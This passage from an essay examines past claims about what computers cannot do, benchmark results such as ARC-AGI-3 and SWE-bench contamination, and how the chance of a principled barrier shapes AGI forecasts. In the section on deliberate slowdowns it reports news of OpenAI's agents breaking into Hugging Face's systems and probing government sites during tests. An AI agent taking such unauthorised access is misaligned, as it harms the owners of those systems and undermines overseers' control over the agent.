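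Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus accepted that computers could play checkers but thought chess was, in practice, different in kind. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about 30 in chess and 7 in checkers. A program that looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, would therefore examine about 729 million sequences in chess and 118,000 in checkers. A computer about 6,200 times faster would make up the difference, and computer speeds increased by much more than that over the next thirty years.

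On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Deep Blue did not need a complete definition of danger, because it could often search far enough ahead to find out whether it would lose a piece. Dreyfus's claim was about what digital computers could achieve, and for chess it was wrong, although a defender can fairly point out that people don't play chess like this.

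### Why the Dartmouth forecast failed

Simon's deadline for chess was thirty years too early. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 was even more optimistic. It suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Armstrong and colleagues write that predictions this plausible have rarely turned out so wrong.

"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" argues that people at the time had better reason to believe the Dartmouth group than Dreyfus. The group included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the IBM 701 computer. They had divided the problem into parts and knew that searching through every possibility would be inefficient. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no training in computing, yet he correctly predicted that programs would have trouble with ambiguity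 and context, and that the optimism of 1965 would fade.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth group misjudged which tasks were hard. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so it seemed reasonable to expect that computers would soon manage English, which children learn without much trouble. But expecting human abilities from a machine like the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

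In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Machines have since completed the task of using language. The Dartmouth group was badly wrong about timing, but its conjecture that machines could in principle simulate intelligence has become more plausible. Dreyfus judged the timing better but was wrong about some of the things he said digital computers would never do. Failed optimistic forecasts show that a task was harder than people thought, but they are not evidence that it is impossible.

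### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan a series of moves. The games require only very basic knowledge, so learning more facts is little help.

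ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The best AI model at the time did not come close. The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper "ARC-AGI-3" gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026).

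OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model reasons before it moves.

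| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

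OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping past reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the company's scores. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The gap therefore seems to come mainly from memory. With the Standard harness, Astra has to select what to write down for later use, and it loses the rest of its reasoning. When it keeps that reasoning, it works out the rules of these games almost every time. Some of the very low scores in March may also have been partly due to the set-up, so they were poor evidence that the models are fundamentally unable to learn new rules.

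Astra's 99.9 per cent is the relevant score for whether any digital computer can learn such games, because the memory software can fairly be counted as part of the computer. Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra's lower score also shows a real weakness, because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

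ARC Prize had predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it would need many more moves than a person, so efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among people who completed that level. This was a demanding baseline because it excluded people who gave up. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

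ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is true of few jobs. The result refutes the claim that digital computers cannot learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, but it does not show that computers can learn everything a person can.

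### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A high score may not show that a machine can solve the problems on a test if it has already seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith emphasize this in their 2026 paper. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. AI companies used it for years to advertise their models. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's own tests.

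In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The problems and their solutions were on the public web, so they had probably been in the training data.

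Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If all of them rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84 per cent. Top systems were scoring near 80 per cent, so the test was no longer a good measure of their ability.

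Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which includes problems from private code. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that scores dropped partly because the new problems were longer and harder. The 23 per cent score is also a problem for them, because models that could only repeat their training data should have solved almost none of the private problems.

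Tests that rely on judging which answer is better can also mislead. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Scores vary partly by luck, so the best of many versions will tend to look better than it is. AI models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

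They write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis", because their thesis covers all machines and a faulty test is one particular failure. In their view, the audits weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence but provide no evidence that machines can't have it. They are right, so their thesis has to rest on the argument from complex systems.

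The problem of leaked answers affects some successes more than others. Deep Blue could not have memorised its games against Kasparov, because nobody had played them yet. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a version of ARC-AGI-3 whose games are not public, so it probably did not memorise the solutions either. However, developers can practise on the public games, and some of the improvement since March may come from skill at this type of puzzle. Finding out how much would require tests on other kinds of unfamiliar task.

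### From past errors to the next claim

People have often been wrong about what computers can't do, but this doesn't show that the next such claim will be wrong too. Some of the earlier claims were less absolute than they sounded. Kahneman recalls that in the 1950s someone asked his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel whether computers would ever understand language. Bar-Hillel answered "Never", and immediately explained that he meant "at least 50 years". Other claims mainly described the programs of the day. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, wrote that a researcher could not make a machine do anything "original" without painstakingly instructing it how.

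| Claimant and date | Wording | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1950s | Computers would "Never" understand language, meaning "at least 50 years" | None agreed | Right about the fifty years; whether language models understand is disputed |
| Burck, 1964 | No "original" work until a person has "painstakingly instructed" the machine | None agreed | Doubtful; Astra invented its own shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games |
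| Dreyfus, 1965 | "no chess program can play even amateur chess" | Mac Hack, 1967 | Out of date within two years |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess and go "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers | Deep Blue, 1997 | Refuted for chess |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Everyday language and other informal activities "totally intractable" | Language models | Refuted for much translation and conversation |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Nobody could extend machine learning "to cope with human dialogue" | Chatbots | Refuted for ordinary conversation; open for dialogue "in its full generality" |
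| Brooks, 2025 | Today's humanoids "Won't Learn Dexterity" | Robots handling objects | Open |
| ARC Prize, by March 2026 | Efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI" | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Refuted for these games |

The table overrepresents claims that machines have refuted, because people are more likely to remember and repeat a confident "never" that turned out to be wrong. For example, people tell the story of Dreyfus and Mac Hack because it is funny.

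Even if people remembered every claim that no computer will ever do some task, the settled claims would be a biased sample. A machine can refute such a claim by doing the task, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Without proofs, the settled claims would therefore all be refuted ones, even if most claims of this kind were true. The number of refutations shows that people make these claims too readily, but not how likely the next one is to be false.

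Claims backed by proofs have held up much better. No computer has solved the halting problem, and no one-layer perceptron has learned to detect when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The claims that failed mostly rested on what existing programs could not do, often with a theory to explain why. So it is reasonable to be suspicious of a new claim that rests mainly on the failures of current models. Kahneman complained that people who say what AI "cannot do" are either saying something trivial about the present or making a claim about the next thirty years without defending it. But anyone who rejects a claim with a serious argument behind it needs to answer that argument, and listing other people's mistakes does not do that.

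Optimists' records are also scored selectively. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself put his score at 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

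A fairer test of impossibility claims would start with a list of claims compiled before the results were known, and record the task, the kind of machine and what would count as success for each. Armstrong and colleagues used a similar list for forecasts, a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. But only 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI, and there is no date on which to check a claim that something will never happen.

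## How the distinction changes forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecasters usually state a chance that AGI will exist by a certain year. That number combines two judgements: how likely it is that people can build AGI at all, and how soon they will build it if they can. Let *b* be the probability of a principled barrier, and *F*(*t*) the probability that AGI arrives by year *t* if there is no barrier. Then

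P(AGI by *t*) = (1 − *b*) × *F*(*t*).

The possibility of a barrier in principle limits the chance that AGI will ever arrive. Someone who gives such a barrier a 10 per cent chance should never put the chance of AGI above 90 per cent, however distant the date. A practical difficulty affects when AGI is likely to arrive. If a chip shortage delayed everything by ten years, the chance of AGI by 2045 would fall to what it had been for 2035, but the chance that AGI would arrive eventually would stay the same.

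Suppose this person also thinks that, without a barrier, AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. The overall forecast for 2045 is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. If 2045 passes without AGI, either there is a barrier, which had a probability of 10 per cent, or AGI is possible but late, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. The probability of a barrier becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.36) ≈ 22 per cent.

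If this person had thought AGI 95 per cent likely by 2045 without a barrier, the figure would be about 69 per cent.

Mild doubts that AGI is possible in principle make little difference to forecasts for the near future. Dropping the 10 per cent doubt would raise the forecast for 2045 only from 54 to 60 per cent, while halving *F* would cut it to 27 per cent. Strong doubts matter much more, because someone who thinks a barrier more likely than not must put the chance of AGI below 50 per cent for any year, however distant.

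### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with good records of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports separate answers, from April and May 2026, on whether AGI will arrive and when. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

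Multiplying the two parts gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which a straight line between the panel's figures puts at about 2057.

An expert could be certain that AGI is possible and still answer 80 per cent, because the remaining 20 per cent includes futures in which AGI is possible but does not meet the question's conditions. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. An AGI that cost ten times as much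 as a person would not count, and neither would one that a government kept secret or one that arrived in 2105. A war or a permanent ban could also prevent AGI from being built.

The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report that blurred this distinction.

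The multiplication is also rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, one expert might give AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. A second might say 80 and 20 per cent, and a third 95 and 90 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, and their product is 40 per cent. But the experts' own chances for 2050 are 30, 16 and about 86 per cent, with a median of 30 per cent.

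Medians also do not show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Asking people is a more direct way to measure belief in a barrier. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran an online survey of 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only four of them (3.9 per cent) said that nobody can build AGI, while 22.3 per cent said it already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training.

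The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage, and some of the four may have been thinking of cost. More interestingly, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. That is a claim about present methods, so it belongs in *F*. It justifies a wide range of dates, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, but not a lower eventual total.

### Definitions and conditions

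AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest edition, which appeared in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

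But when researchers were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines could do "better and more cheaply". Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task this way can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. Different definitions can't explain much of that gap, which suggests that many researchers do not have a settled forecast and that the wording of a question strongly affects their answers.

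*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, adds that framing the same question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. For example, AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others how likely it is by a given year. Language models drafted the review under staff direction.

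Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at conferences.

Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus. A July 2026 copy of its list of AGI questions shows a central date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question has stricter criteria, including a robotics test. Neither question requires the system to be cheap or to do every job.

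The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

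| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | As above | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
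| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, with a robotics test | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report results from the 2023 survey with the condition "if science continues undisrupted". The AI Futures Project sets a stricter condition. According to its August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus asks what will actually happen, so its forecasters should allow for wars, laws and pauses.

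To compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one, a reader has to account for the chance that the condition fails. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent.

Even with that adjustment, the AI Futures Project's forecast is not close to the expert panel's, which implies only a 20 per cent chance by 2039. The definitions don't explain the gap either. Lifland and colleagues expect AI sooner even though they require it to be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Some of the gap may come from the panel's conditions about price and agreement, and some from the panel having answered six months earlier. The rest seems to be disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

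The new evidence behind the November forecast came mainly from a report by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, which spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic develops its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

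METR also acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and the public version omits most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. The report is a good reason to expect faster progress, but a weak basis for a forecast as specific as 2027.

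### Methods that assume there is no barrier

One way to forecast AGI is to estimate how much computation a brain uses and then predict when computers will supply as much. At Sejnowski's figure of 10^15 operations a second, which Dennett used against Searle, a brain would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds) of growing up and learning a profession. A forecaster could treat that as the amount needed to train an equally capable machine and predict when a company could afford it.

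Meta used roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, about forty times that amount, to train its largest Llama 3 model, and the model was not AGI. A supporter of the method can answer that brains do more computation than Sejnowski thought, or that current training is less efficient than a child's learning. Either answer may be right. But the forecaster then raises the estimate and moves the date, and no result would lead a forecaster using this method to conclude that AGI will never arrive.

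The method assumes that ordinary computation is sufficient if there is enough of it, which Penrose denies. It also assumes that people can find the right program with a feasible amount of work, which Kalai's conjecture would rule out. Because the method makes these assumptions, it can estimate *F* but cannot also be evidence that *b* is small.

Forecasts from trends rest on a similar assumption. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030 "if recent trends in AI capability growth persist".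 A barrier that affected some of the remaining tasks would break the trend, and forecasters could not detect it from the earlier scores.

The AI Futures Project makes the assumption explicit. Its August update includes a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, estimated that:

- the uplift was then 2, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast;
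- the uplift minus one was doubling every five months;
- an uplift of 20 would correspond to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers.

The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These doublings take 21 months and end in the spring of 2028.

If AI can never do 10 per cent of a programmer's work, programmers could become at most ten times faster, even if the other 90 per cent took no time. An uplift of 20 would never come. At an uplift of 2, however, this case could look the same as one in which AI will eventually do all the work. The project's fuller model rules out a permanent limit of this kind. It represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100 per cent, so AI must eventually do them all. The modellers chose this curve because they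 thought it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. They may well be right, but the model assumes this rather than establishing it.

Even the way analysts process survey answers can exclude the possibility of a barrier. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts receives three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fits a continuous curve to them and then combines the curves. Because an ordinary probability distribution over dates adds up to 100 per cent, the fitted curve approaches certainty even for someone who believes in a barrier, unless the analyst reserves some probability for "never".

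Trend forecasts have nevertheless done better lately than forecasts that expected a slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders had expected it to be slightly too fast. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, for instance, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed the result.

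This record is a reason to forecast earlier dates for similar kinds of work, but eighteen months of rapid progress is much weaker evidence about whether the trend can continue all the way to AGI.

### Chips, power, money and data

Practical limits affect *F* by changing how fast developers can add resources. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more computation than today's models. Developers who quadruple their computation every year will reach that amount in about five years, but if shortages allow them only to double it, they will need about ten. If there is a principled barrier, adding computation will not produce AGI at either rate.

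Chip shortages can last for years because new factories take years to build. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* expects a worldwide shortage of computing capacity from about 2028 and lists it as one reason AGI might come later than the post's median date of 2034. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The post gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI after 2045 or never, and includes the very late dates mostly to allow for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". Like the panel's 20 per cent, this figure does not measure belief that AGI is impossible in principle.

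**Power** is a limit because a data centre needs a great deal of it in one place. "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. New power stations and transmission lines are also slow to build.

In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) shows how much such limits can affect a forecast. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, published a new model in December 2025 that moved the typical date for an automated coder to May 2031, about four years later than before. The article attributes the change to power shortages, delays in building data centres and the limited supply of chips. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder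 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update moved the forecast earlier still. These revisions all changed the date but not the cap.

Dennett asked who would pay for a conscious robot, and expected that nobody would. Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", reports that the four companies planned to spend $725 billion on data centres and other long-term assets that year, up 77 per cent from 2025. For comparison, the whole Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money.

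The spending shows that companies will pay for capable machines on a scale that Dennett's examples did not suggest. It does not show that AGI is affordable, because nobody knows what AGI would cost. Most of the money pays for serving existing customers as well as for research, and none of it is for the human-like conscious agent that Dennett had in mind.

Spending can't keep growing at 77 per cent a year. At that rate the four companies would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, and by 2033 more than the annual output of the United States today. Growth has to slow well before then, and it will slow sooner if the companies don't recover their investment. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year but far less than the planned investment. If AGI has not arrived by the time spending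 levels off, progress will depend more on better methods.

**Data** is harder to measure, because the amount a developer needs depends on the task. Developers can generate training data from programming and mathematics problems, since a computer can check each attempt. A computer can't check a negotiation or a piece of business advice in the same way, and few examples exist of the best human work. In its August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its model has no separate limit on data. Eli Lifland thought including one would make his forecast dates a little later.

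METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing capacity or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion also covers only one company and one year, so it is weak evidence about 2035.

### Deliberate slowdowns

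Developers may also decide not to build AGI, or governments may stop them. Chalmers thought this was the most likely kind of defeater for his arguments. It was hypothetical in 2010, but in 2026 companies began to hold back, at least briefly.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (Axios, August 2026). It paused training again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" (Associated Press, September 2026). Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, wrote that safety was becoming a more direct limit on the development of leading models (quoted in Insider.gr's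 *Bloomberg*).

On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Many researchers seem to support at least some of these proposals. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

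Support for a slowdown does not mean that development has slowed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was studying Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and found the company moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A two-week pause hardly changes a forecast for 2045. A treaty that lasted for decades would change it a great deal, but unlike a mathematical theorem, a treaty can be repealed.

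Slowdowns also make the absence of AGI weaker evidence of a barrier. In the example at the start, the probability of a barrier rose from 10 to 22 per cent when 2045 passed without AGI. Suppose instead that governments had banned the necessary research, so that even without a barrier AGI had only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. The probability of a barrier would then rise only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.81), or about 11 per cent, and people would learn almost nothing about whether AGI was possible.

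### Chalmers's changing estimates

In his 2019 debate with Dennett, Chalmers said of general human intelligence, "It's not happening in the next twenty years." In the transcript Brockman published, Chalmers also said that superintelligence would not come in twenty or fifty years. He had never seen an obstacle in principle, so his caution was about *F*. He had taken a similar view in 2010, saying that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

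His later estimates, which sound much bolder, concern consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), he thought it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that, within ten years, developers would extend language models with features such as senses, memory and unified goals, and at least a 50 per cent chance that such systems would be conscious. Multiplying these gives at least a 25 per cent chance of conscious systems within ten years. The second factor works like 1 − *b*, because it allows for the possibility that no such machine could be conscious, however well it performed.

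By October 2025 he was saying that there was "really a significant chance" of conscious language models within five or ten years. Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* reports that he made the remark at a symposium in Dennett's memory and added that the possibility of creating such systems "doesn't mean we should create them".

Chalmers's two statements are about different events, so they don't show that he brought his forecast of AGI forward, even though five or ten years from 2025 is earlier than the 2039 implied by his remark to Dennett.

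The 2019 statement has the advantage that people can check it on a set date. The expert panel's figures imply a roughly 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, which would prove Chalmers wrong. Lifland and colleagues think AGI may arrive before 2028.
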